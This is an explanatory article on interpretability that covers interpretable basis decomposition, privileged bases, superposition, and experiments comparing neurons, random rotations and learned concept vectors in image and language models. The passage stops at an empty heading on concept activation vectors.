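# Interpretable basis decomposition and the recovery of concepts that are not aligned with single neurons

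## Neurons, directions and changes of basis

Interpretable basis decomposition is a method for explaining why a neural network that classifies images chose one label over another. It rewrites the weights behind a label's score as a sum of directions, each of which stands for a concept with an ordinary name, such as "sky" or "bed". The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. It addresses the common difficulty that, although some parts of a network match a single human concept, many concepts appear only as a pattern across several parts. Such a pattern is called a distributed representation, an idea that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1986.

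### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation vector for that input, and each entry is the value of one neuron. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images in the early work, produce one such list for every location on a coarse grid over the image. A neuron in these networks (also called a "unit", "filter" or "channel") therefore has a map of values.

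A layer with 256 neurons produces vectors with 256 entries, each a point in a 256-dimensional activation space. The neuron basis is the coordinate system in which each axis corresponds to one neuron. Other coordinate systems describe the same points equally well. Any 256 directions form a basis if every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way.

The dot product measures how much of an activation vector lies along a direction. To compute it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If the direction has length 1, the dot product is the distance that the activation vector extends along it. Each neuron's axis is one of infinitely many directions, and the dot product with the length-1 vector along that axis is the neuron's value.

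The usual way to find the direction for a concept is to train a linear classifier on activation vectors from examples with and without the concept. The classifier computes c · a + b, where a is the activation vector, c is a list of learned weights and b is a constant (the bias). It labels an example as having the concept when the result is above zero. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface through activation space, and c is perpendicular to it. Researchers then use c as the concept vector, the direction that stands for the concept (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*). The network's last layer uses the same formula to compute the score for class k, w · a + b, where w is the class weight vector for k and b is that class's bias. Concept vectors from the layer just before the scores therefore lie in the same space as class weight vectors,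 so one can try to write a class weight vector as a sum of concept vectors.

A linear classifier's success at detecting a concept does not prove that a layer has a feature for that concept. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a layer with one neuron for each pairing of a colour and a shape, such as red circle or blue square. A linear classifier could detect red well by weighting all the red neurons equally, but Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that the layer has a "red" feature.

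### A rotation of two neurons

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons, one that detects sky and one that detects grass. Pure sky gives the activation vector (1, 0) and pure grass gives (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes the axes but keeps all lengths and angles. The rotation is given by the orthogonal matrix Q, with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The table shows the two concepts, a mixed image location, and one set of weights in the next layer before and after the rotation.

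| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Grass | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Location with 3 parts sky, 1 part grass | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Weights in the next layer | (2, −1) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| Score from those weights | 5 | 5 |

Each new coordinate now depends on both concepts. The first goes up for sky and down for grass, and the second goes up equally for both. Someone who inspected these two neurons one at a time would find them hard to name. But the original amounts can still be recovered exactly. The dot product of (1.41, 2.83) with the rotated sky direction (0.71, 0.71) is 3, and with the rotated grass direction it is 1. Multiplying by the transpose of Q (its rows and columns swapped), which is the inverse rotation, recovers both amounts at once.

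The last two rows of the table show why rotating the activations need not change what the rest of the network computes. If the next layer's weights rotate with the activations, every dot product stays the same: (Qw) · (Qa) = w · a. The next layer does this by absorbing the inverse rotation into its weights.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) shows that the same thing works in a transformer language model with 200 million parameters. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The researchers first replaced the model's normalisation step with one that is identical in every rotated basis. They then multiplied a random rotation, or its inverse, into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's average error barely changed, by much less than the difference between two training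 runs with different random starting points.

### Polysemantic neurons with and without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several concepts that people consider unrelated. Researchers often explain such neurons by superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, and people sometimes use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as synonyms. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) distinguishes them carefully but then, for brevity, uses "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". The rotated sky and grass neurons show why the difference matters. Concepts can be arranged in activation space in at least three ways.

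**Aligned.** Each concept lies along one neuron's axis, like sky and grass before the rotation. Reading the neurons is enough.

In the **rotated** case, the concepts lie along axes other than the neurons' own, but there are no more concepts than dimensions. The neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because two concepts fit in two dimensions without overlapping. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same 45-degree example to argue that polysemanticity depends on the coordinate system, while the angles between concept directions do not. Olah calls this the trivial sense of "distributed", since the geometry is that of an undistributed representation after a rotation.

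Concepts are **superposed** when a space represents more of them than it has dimensions. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, so some concept directions must overlap, and no rotation can give each concept its own axis.

Shi and colleagues give a small example of superposition in which three concepts share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. When two concepts are present at strength 1, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are equally present, the vectors cancel and the layer's output is the same as for an empty input. Superposition therefore works mainly for concepts that rarely occur together.

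Small networks do learn such arrangements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a model to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the model kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have more room than these two-dimensional examples suggest.

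The definitions of superposition disagree on a borderline case, in which two concepts in a plane lie 60 degrees apart. Elhage, Hume and colleagues would not call this superposition, since the two directions are linearly independent and a suitable linear map (though not a rotation) separates them exactly. Shi and colleagues would, because their definition requires only that directions overlap and that some procedure can still recover the concepts. Comparing the number of concepts with the number of dimensions is the more useful test here, since it determines whether any basis could list all the concepts.

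Polysemantic neurons alone are not enough to tell whether a network's concepts are rotated or superposed. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that such neurons can arise by accident even when a network has ample neurons for every feature. Random starting weights happen to assign two features to one neuron, and training strengthens the overlap. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. The distinction matters in practice because the right change of basis would recover all the concepts if they are merely rotated, but a basis has too few directions if they are superposed. This is why researchers use learned dictionaries with more directions than neurons.

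### What can make the neuron axes special

For purely linear operations, nothing distinguishes the neuron axes from any others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Applying any invertible matrix to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model with different coordinates. They call a basis that can be changed in this way non-privileged. A privileged basis is one that the architecture or the training treats differently from other bases.

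The neuron axes are usually privileged because of the nonlinear function between layers, most commonly ReLU in these networks. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. It acts on each neuron separately, so the result depends on where the axes are. Pure grass, (0, 1), passes through ReLU unchanged. If the vector is rotated first, it becomes (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). Rotating back then gives (0.5, 0.5), so a location with only grass is now represented as half sky. Rotating before the ReLU therefore changes the computation, even if the rotation is reversed afterward. A rotation after the ReLU is harmless if the next layer's weights undo it.

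A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to align with individual neurons but does not guarantee it. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that a network with such a basis may still represent features as combinations of neurons.

Some experiments suggest that the nonlinear function does give networks an incentive to align their activations with the axes it is applied along. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, with the nonlinear function applied along axes other than the neurons. Bird avoided, as far as possible, other training choices that might favour particular axes. After training, the activation vectors clustered around the new axes and did not align with the neurons. This is good evidence that the nonlinear function was responsible, at least in networks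 of that size (one representative layer had 24 neurons). *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports a related result for convolutional classifiers of small images. Retraining could not undo a random rotation of the learned representation, and the error rose about as much as it does when the early layers keep random, untrained weights.

Training can privilege a basis even where the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their transformer sometimes took extreme values. After a random rotation, the values followed an ordinary bell curve, which showed that the original axes were unusual. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up on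 a model with 12 million parameters, found no privileged basis in the residual stream after training with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling.

Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient (the list of slopes that guides each update). As Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, squaring does not commute with rotation. Squaring (1, 0) and then rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5). This does not make the axes meaningful, because an axis can have unusual statistics without matching any concept that a person would recognise.

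### Broden and the test of meaning

Experiments can test whether neuron axes in trained image networks match human concepts better than other axes do. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) set out two possibilities. Interpretability might be a generic property of the representation, so that almost any direction would reveal some concept. Or interpretable directions might be rare, and training might produce a special basis that aligns concepts with neurons. Rotating a trained layer can distinguish between these possibilities, provided there is an objective way to score how well a direction matches a concept.

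The early vision experiments share a dataset called Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which merges five existing image collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. It has labels for 1,197 concepts of six types: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel from the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". With pixel labels, a researcher can check whether a neuron is active *where* the concept is, which is a stricter test than whether the neuron is active on images that contain the concept.

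Broden's coverage is uneven, with an average of about 59,000 sample images per colour but only 38 per scene. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron matching an understandable concept will score poorly if Broden has no label for it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningless.

This leaves two questions about any trained network. The first is whether anyone can find the directions along which it stores its concepts, which need not align with single neurons and may outnumber them. The second is whether those directions, once found, mean anything to people. They may not, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a network may consistently use a concept for which no human word exists.

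## Matching neurons to concepts, and what rotation does to the match

If a neuron stands for "lamp", it should be most active in the parts of an image where the lamps are. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues used this idea to build a scoring procedure that automatically labels every neuron in a convolutional layer. The procedure can score any other direction in the same way, so they could use it to check whether neurons match concepts better than random directions do.

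### Scoring a neuron against labelled regions

The procedure runs the trained network over every image in Broden and records each neuron's map of values. It then sets each neuron's threshold to the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset, so neurons with generally large values gain no advantage. The maps in late layers are much coarser than the images, so the procedure enlarges them to full size by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map is above the threshold form the neuron's mask.

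The score for a neuron and a concept is the overlap between the mask and the pixels that carry the concept's label, divided by the area that the two cover together. This is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the neuron's mask on image x, L(x) is the set of pixels with the concept's label, and the bars denote the number of pixels. Both sums are taken over the dataset before dividing, so a chance overlap on one image cannot produce a high score. The sums exclude images that have no labels of the concept's type, since a photograph with only texture labels gives no information about whether a neuron detects dogs.

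Suppose the "lamp" labels cover 1,000 pixels and a neuron's mask covers 400, of which 100 fall on lamps. The overlap is 100 and the combined area is 1,300, so the IoU is 0.077. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it takes the label with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of distinct concepts among its neurons' labels, so ten lamp neurons count as one.

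A detector that meets the 0.04 cut-off does at least eight times better than chance, because a mask covering a random 0.5% of the pixels would score at most about 0.005 on average. The size of the mask also limits the score. If a mask covers 0.5% of the relevant pixels and the concept covers 10% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, the neuron fails however accurate it is. The procedure is therefore better suited to small objects, such as lamps, than to concepts that cover a large share of the pixels.

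In the longer account of the same work, Zhou and colleagues compared the labels with human judgement. They showed raters the image patches that most activated each neuron and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, the raters considered 194 of 256 neurons interpretable. For these neurons they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Some of the disagreements are mild. For example, the procedure labelled one neuron "crosswalk" and people labelled it "horizontal lines". The labels in late layers seem good enough for comparing neurons with other directions.

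### Neurons against random directions

Bau and colleagues were responding to a well-known negative result. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. They looked for a common theme among the images that gave a neuron its highest values, then did the same for random directions in the layer's activation space. Both kinds of image set seemed to have themes, in a classifier of handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. If they were right, researchers who found a "lamp neuron" would have found equally good concepts along any other direction, and had looked at neurons only because neurons are convenient.

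If nearly every direction matches some concept, the axes of a rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the neurons do, though different ones. If training aligns concepts with neurons, the rotated axes should match fewer concepts.

Bau and colleagues ran this test on conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They drew a random rotation Q of the layer's 256-dimensional activation space, with every rotation equally likely, and multiplied each activation vector by it. They then scored the 256 new coordinates as if they were neurons. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original.

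The experiment also included partial rotations. Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of separate turns in 128 planes at right angles to each other. The partial rotation Q^α turns each plane through a fraction α of its full angle, so α = 0 leaves the layer unchanged and α = 1 applies all of Q. The number of unique detectors fell steadily as α rose. A direction close to a neuron can therefore still match a concept, as expected if the match depends on how much of the neuron's signal the direction keeps.

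The number of detectors also dropped when Zhou and colleagues tried other rotations and networks. They repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on a larger set of scenes and ten times on one trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs of objects. The drop was larger in the scene network, which had more detectors before rotation.

One of their examples suggests why Szegedy and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In the rotated layer, the best direction for "head" looked convincing because the image patches with the highest values consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. The top few images show what a direction responds to most strongly, but not how many heads it misses or how often it responds to something else. People are also good at finding a theme in any small set of pictures.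 The IoU largely avoids both problems, so the later experiment is much better evidence on this point.

### What follows from the drop

Despite the drop, the rotated layer keeps all of its information, since the inverse rotation recovers it. Zhou and colleagues also checked that ordinary training still works after the rotation. They took an AlexNet trained on scenes, froze it up to the pooling step after conv5, rotated the activations at that point, and retrained the layers above from new random weights. Retraining raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. A rotation can therefore lower interpretability by this measure with almost no effect on the layer's usefulness for the task.

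It matters whether the rotation comes before or after the ReLU. Zhou and colleagues rotated after it, where the next layer's weights can absorb the change. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) rotated layers of a small image classifier just before the ReLU, then trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost significantly more accuracy than when they only reordered the neurons and rescaled each one. Zhou and colleagues' retraining result therefore shows that the concepts survive a rotation of the activations after the ReLU, but not that a network would work equally well with its ReLUs applied along arbitrary axes of a representation it had already learned.

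The drop also does not show that neurons are the *best* directions, because random directions are a very weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a neuron's axis is typically about 0.06 (1 divided by the square root of 256). Each rotated axis is a blend of all 256 neurons in which none has much weight. If a concept's direction lies 30 degrees from the nearest neuron's axis, the cosine between them is 0.87. That neuron would match the concept much better than a random axis would, but the concept's own direction would match it better still.

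This possibility falls between the two hypotheses. Meaningful directions could be rare, as the second hypothesis holds, and lie closer to the neurons than expected by chance, but not exactly along them. Bau and colleagues claim only that their result is consistent with training converging to a special basis. Going further requires searching for better directions, for example by learning a weighted combination of neurons for each concept.

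In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on 12 language models, using a range of linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. For each property, they found the single axis whose values correlated best with it on one set of examples, then measured the correlation on other examples. They did this with the models' own axes, with random rotations, and with a rotation they optimised to make the match as close as possible.

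The models' own axes, which are their individual neurons, had a higher average correlation than the random rotations, but only by 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the type of property. The optimised rotation did far better than the neurons in all 12 models and for every type of property. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks at once did as well as separate rotations for each task.

The optimised rotation has a built-in advantage. The 16 tasks contain 23 target properties, while the activation vectors have hundreds of entries, so a rotation has room to point a different axis at each target. Its score roughly measures how well a linear classifier can detect the properties. As Olah's layer of coloured shapes illustrates, a classifier can do this even when the layer has no feature for the property.

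Image networks may be closer to the ideal than language models. de Varda and colleagues cite work by Khosla and colleagues (2026) in which the neurons of vision networks came much nearer to the best possible rotation. But that work measured how well the axes of different networks and brains agree, not how well they match named concepts.

The 80% figure also depends on how Network Dissection counts detectors. It counts a direction only if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so a modest decline in many scores could greatly reduce the total. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports their comparisons between networks more than it supports any particular percentage.

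The threshold on activations has a subtler effect because it keeps only the highest values. Bird criticises the method for this restriction to positive activations. A neuron has no negative values after a ReLU, but a rotated axis can, because it adds some neurons and subtracts others. The method misses any concept that drives the axis strongly negative. This difference could account for some of the 80%.

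Neurons and rotated axes are matched against the same list of concepts, Broden, so gaps in the list matter less for this comparison than for the absolute numbers. The gaps would bias the comparison only if rotated axes were more likely than neurons to match concepts that Broden lacks. This is hard to rule out, but there is no reason to expect it.

Counting detectors neuron by neuron is a more basic limitation. In the earlier example of sky and grass neurons, a 45-degree rotation could reduce the number of detectors from two to zero, even though the amounts of sky and grass could still be recovered exactly from the layer. A neuron that detects two unrelated concepts is counted for only one. A layer with more neurons also has more chances to match a concept. In a variant of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues tripled the number of conv5 neurons to 768 and found many more unique detectors, although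 accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. A further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons made little difference.

Because the total counts each concept only once, it could fall just because the rotated axes all matched the same few common concepts. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, a deeper and more modern classifier, but measured the share of axes that match a concept, and this fell too. Together, these choices make the exact size of the drop fairly uninformative, but they seem very unlikely to explain the whole effect. Szegedy and colleagues' claim does not hold for these layers.

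### Why training favours some axes

Godfrey and colleagues made precise the argument that ReLU privileges the neuron axes. They asked for which invertible matrices A applying A before the ReLU is the same as applying some matrix B after it, so that ReLU(Aa) = B · ReLU(a) for every activation vector a. Without a nonlinear function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number qualify. Swapping two neurons or doubling a neuron's value has the same effect before the ReLU as after it, but no matrix applied after the ReLU can reproduce the effect of a 45-degree rotation applied before it.

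The matrices that qualify map the neuron axes onto one another. Godfrey and colleagues also proved a converse: if all of these matrices preserve a finite set of directions, every direction in the set lies along a neuron axis, either positive or negative. We can therefore recover the neuron axes from the ReLU alone, without knowing the trained weights.

If the ReLU ties concepts to neurons, removing it should remove the neurons' advantage, and rotation can test this. ResNet-50 consists of blocks that add their output to their input, with a ReLU after each addition. Godfrey and colleagues trained a version without these ReLUs, which still classified 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly. They also tested a ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no nonlinear function at that point. They applied the same partial rotations as Bau and colleagues and scored the results with Broden.

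| Network | ReLU after each block? | Effect of rotation on the share of axes that match a concept |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The modified ResNet-50 is the most informative case because it differs from the original mainly in the missing ReLUs. It and the ConvNeXt also had far fewer matching neurons to begin with, so rotation may have done no harm partly because there were few matches to lose. But this cannot explain why matches increased in the ConvNeXt and in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50, a result Godfrey and colleagues describe as surprising. In these layers, random directions matched concepts more often than neurons did. Any advantage neurons have therefore depends on the layer, and researchers cannot assume it for neural networks in general.

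Bird investigated the cause by moving the axes of the nonlinear function instead of removing the function. The spotlight resonance method showed that the activations follow those axes. It sweeps an imaginary spotlight through the plane containing two of the directions along which the function acts, and records the share of activation vectors inside the beam at each angle. In the main example, a vector is inside the beam if its cosine with the beam's centre is at least 0.9, which means it is within about 26 degrees of the centre. If activations cluster around the chosen directions, the share rises each time the beam passes one, whereas it stays flat if they are spread evenly over the angles.

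In that example, an autoencoder for handwritten digits, the share was low before training. After training, it rose and fell in a pattern that matched the directions Bird had chosen. In some planes the beam contained around 90% of the data at its peak, and in many others it contained almost nothing, so the activations gathered around only some of the available directions. A sweep along random axes in a smaller network gave no comparable pattern. The middle layer had no nonlinear function immediately before it that could have pushed the activations into place directly, so the network must have learned weights that put them there.

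This is much stronger evidence about cause than about meaning, because the method measures where activations lie, not what they stand for. Bird also looked for concepts in an autoencoder trained on small photographs and found, among others, a direction that responded one way to ships and aeroplanes and the opposite way to frogs and horses. Bird interprets it as sky and water versus woodland, but acknowledges that this is subjective. These cases are hand-picked, much like the evidence that misled Szegedy and colleagues. Godfrey and colleagues complement Bird's experiments by both changing the nonlinear function and scoring the axes against labelled concepts.

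Other training choices also affect how well neurons match concepts. Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet on the same scenes. Three runs that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors and accuracies of about 50.0%. A version with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's values to a standard average and spread, was slightly more accurate, at 50.5%, but had significantly fewer detectors. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, lowered accuracy to 49.2% and produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

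Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation evens out the scales of different directions, which lets a network rotate its axes easily as it learns. They present this as an intuition, and there are reasons to doubt it. Standard batch normalisation handles each neuron separately, so it is tied to the neuron axes. ResNet and DenseNet, which both use it, had the most unique detectors of the five architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared. But these networks also have many more neurons in the layer concerned, and VGG, an older design without batch normalisation, had the most unique detectors relative to its number of neurons. The experiment shows that two networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ a lot in how well their neurons match concepts, but it does not isolate the reason.

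The extreme values in a transformer's residual stream need another explanation, because no nonlinear function acts on the stream's individual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimiser after ruling out other causes. They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. Kurtosis stayed as high or rose when they replaced the normalisation step with one that favours no axes, which ruled out that step. Another possible cause was the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

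To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. In the first model, all layers shared one rotation, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream but appeared in the rotated coordinates the layers used. In the second model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the extreme values almost vanished everywhere. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one. The extreme values therefore arise when many layers work in the same coordinates, and they are not needed for learning. Elhage and colleagues took the results as strong evidence against the precision hypothesis, which left the Adam optimizer as the remaining explanation.

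In the follow-up test, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, kurtosis rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam. Without Adam, it stayed at about the bell-curve value, but the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This shows that Adam caused the extreme values in that model, but not whether it also moves concepts toward the axes. de Varda and colleagues suggest that it might, by letting a coordinate of the stream inherit the behaviour of a few neurons that write to it, but they did not test this.

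They established that the preference for certain axes is mostly learned. They compared pairs of Pythia language models that differed in random starting weights and the order of training data. At each stage of training, they measured how much better the two models' axes matched each other than randomly rotated axes did. At the start, the advantage was 0.003 in average correlation, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and most of the increase came late in training.

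Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under some conditions, separately trained networks must agree on axes. Suppose that at each of two successive layers, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's values before the ReLU into the other's. Each ReLU neuron creates a kink, a sudden change of slope, at the inputs where its value crosses zero. The kink carries over into the next layer, and no linear map can erase it. Every kink in one network must therefore coincide with a kink in the other, so the neurons correspond one to one, apart from their scale. The argument covers only neurons that cross zero on the data and that the next layer uses. Harder tasks require more such neurons, so they should produce more agreement.

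Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small image classifier to the late layers of another. When the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons, the combined network lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, it lost almost none. Much of what the two networks share can therefore be matched neuron by neuron, but some of it exists only in combinations of neurons. The theorem also concerns only agreement between networks, and two networks could share an axis that nobody has a name for.

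Agreement is much weaker in the residual stream, to which the theorem does not apply. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by what is essentially a random rotation. Fitting one rotation to a single batch of activations was enough to transfer learned dictionaries of directions from one model to the other. De Varda and colleagues found shared axes between different language models, but the average correlation between matched axes was 0.27, and it was still 0.25 after a random rotation. The two results are compatible if the models' residual streams are slightly biased toward the same axes and otherwise differ by an arbitrary rotation. Single coordinates are therefore a poor place to start looking for concepts in a residual stream.

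## Concepts as weighted combinations of neurons

Broden has labels for more than four times as many concepts as AlexNet's conv5 layer has neurons. Even if every neuron detected a different concept perfectly, most concepts would have no neuron of their own. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used this kind of count in *Net2Vec* to argue that a layer must represent at least some concepts with combinations of neurons. They used labelled examples to learn a good combination for each concept. Comparing single neurons with these learned combinations is a much harder test than comparing them with random directions.

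Each combination is a concept vector, with one weight per neuron. Choosing the single best neuron, as Network Dissection does, amounts to setting one weight to 1 and all the others to 0.

### Learning a weight for every filter

Net2Vec starts with the same thresholds as Network Dissection, which turn each filter's map into ones and zeros. It then adds the maps together with a learned weight for each:

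M(x) = σ(Σ w_k · 1(A_k(x) > T_k))

Here A_k(x) is the map of filter k on image x, T_k is the filter's threshold, and w_k is its weight. The term 1(…) equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A location belongs to the predicted region if M(x) is above 0.5 there, which happens when the weights of the filters active at that location sum to more than zero.

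A weighted combination of filters can detect a concept that none of them detects alone. Suppose the vector for "horse" gives a weight of 0.8 to a filter for animal torsos and −1 to a filter for woolly textures. On a horse, only the torso filter is active, so the sum is 0.8 and the location falls inside the predicted region. On a sheep, both filters are active, so the sum is −0.2 and the location falls outside it.

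Fong and Vedaldi learned a weighted combination of filters for each of the 682 concepts that have pixel labels. For each concept, they also picked the single filter with the highest IoU on the same training images, then compared it with the weighted combination on held-out images. In a second task, classification, they predicted only whether an image contained the concept. They averaged each filter's values over the image and learned a weight for each average, plus a bias. Classification needs no pixel labels, so it covered 1,189 concepts, including scenes and textures.

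The table shows how often the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter, in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

| Share of concepts | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (predicting the region) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classification (predicting presence) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

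These shares include ties, but the gains were often large. Even for colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as the best filter. When Fong and Vedaldi compared networks, combinations improved on single filters by a factor of two to four in networks trained on human labels, and five to six in networks trained without them. They suggest that networks trained without human labels spread Broden's concepts over more filters.

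A single filter is a special case of a combination, so a well-trained combination should almost never perform worse than a single filter. The exceptions therefore reflect the training more than the network. Fong and Vedaldi traced the segmentation failures to two causes. Some concepts had very few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, so the weights overfitted, since learning hundreds of weights takes more data than picking one filter. Others covered less than 1% of an image on average, which made training unstable, especially in late layers with coarse maps. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures in conv5 had at most 20 positive training examples, and all but one had fewer than 100.

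For both single filters and combinations, Fong and Vedaldi trained and tested segmentation of each concept only on images that contain it. A vector for "sheep" therefore has to separate sheep from the grass around them, but its score doesn't drop if it also responds to cows in other photographs. The scores show that combinations outline a concept better than single filters do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether combinations respond to that concept alone.

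### How many filters a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi estimated how widely each concept is spread across a layer's filters by keeping only the filters with the largest absolute weights and retraining. Segmentation in conv5 was best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification stopped improving at about 50 filters for most types of concept, though for scenes it came close to its best with 15.

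These figures are rough. For parts and materials, segmentation got worse when more filters were available, because the extra weights made training more likely to settle on a poor solution, even though the extra filters removed no information. The peak therefore depends partly on the amount of data and the training procedure, and a concept may involve more filters than the number at which its segmentation peaks.

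A single filter can also be the best match for several concepts. About 15% of the filters in conv1 were the best match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and about the same share for at least 30 in classification. Some sharing is unavoidable when there are more concepts than filters, but there was more sharing than necessary, because many filters in most layers were not the best match for any concept. The concepts that share a filter are sometimes related. One conv5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person could reasonably call a single concept that the list of labels lacks.

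Single neurons match concepts much better than random directions do. This fits with concepts being weighted combinations of neurons if the filters with high IoU for a concept also have large positive weights in its vector. Fong and Vedaldi tested for this correlation and found it statistically significant for 47% of concepts in conv1 and 82% in conv5. With 256 filters, a correlation of only about 0.16 would pass their test, so significance alone does not imply a close match, although they describe the relationship as often strong.

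A neuron can align with a concept much better than a random direction does and still capture only a small part of it. Suppose a layer represents "horse" with equal weights on 16 of its 256 neurons. If the concept vector has length 1, each of those weights is 0.25, which is also the vector's cosine with each neuron's axis. That is four times the 0.06 typical of a random axis, and a random rotation would destroy this advantage. But each neuron accounts for only a sixteenth of the vector's squared length. In effect, the rotation experiments compared the single neuron's 0.25 with the 0.06 of a random axis, while Net2Vec compared it with the 1 that the full weighted combination reaches.

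The difference between the best single filter and the learned weights is clearest on ordinary images. For concepts such as "dog" and "train", the single filter had an IoU of exactly zero on many images, often because no location exceeded the threshold. Pooling the counts over the dataset hides these misses. When Fong and Vedaldi ranked the remaining images by IoU and showed one from each tenth of the ranking, the learned weights gave recognisable outlines for most of them, even near the bottom, while the single filter did so only near the top.

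The vectors also depend on the task. In conv5, the nearest neighbours of the segmentation vector for "dog" were "cat" and "horse", while those of its classification vector were "muzzle" and "paw". This makes sense because similar animals stand out from the background in similar ways, while a muzzle is good evidence that a dog is somewhere in the image. There is therefore no single concept vector for "dog" that is independent of the examples and task used to learn it.

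### Concept activation vectors

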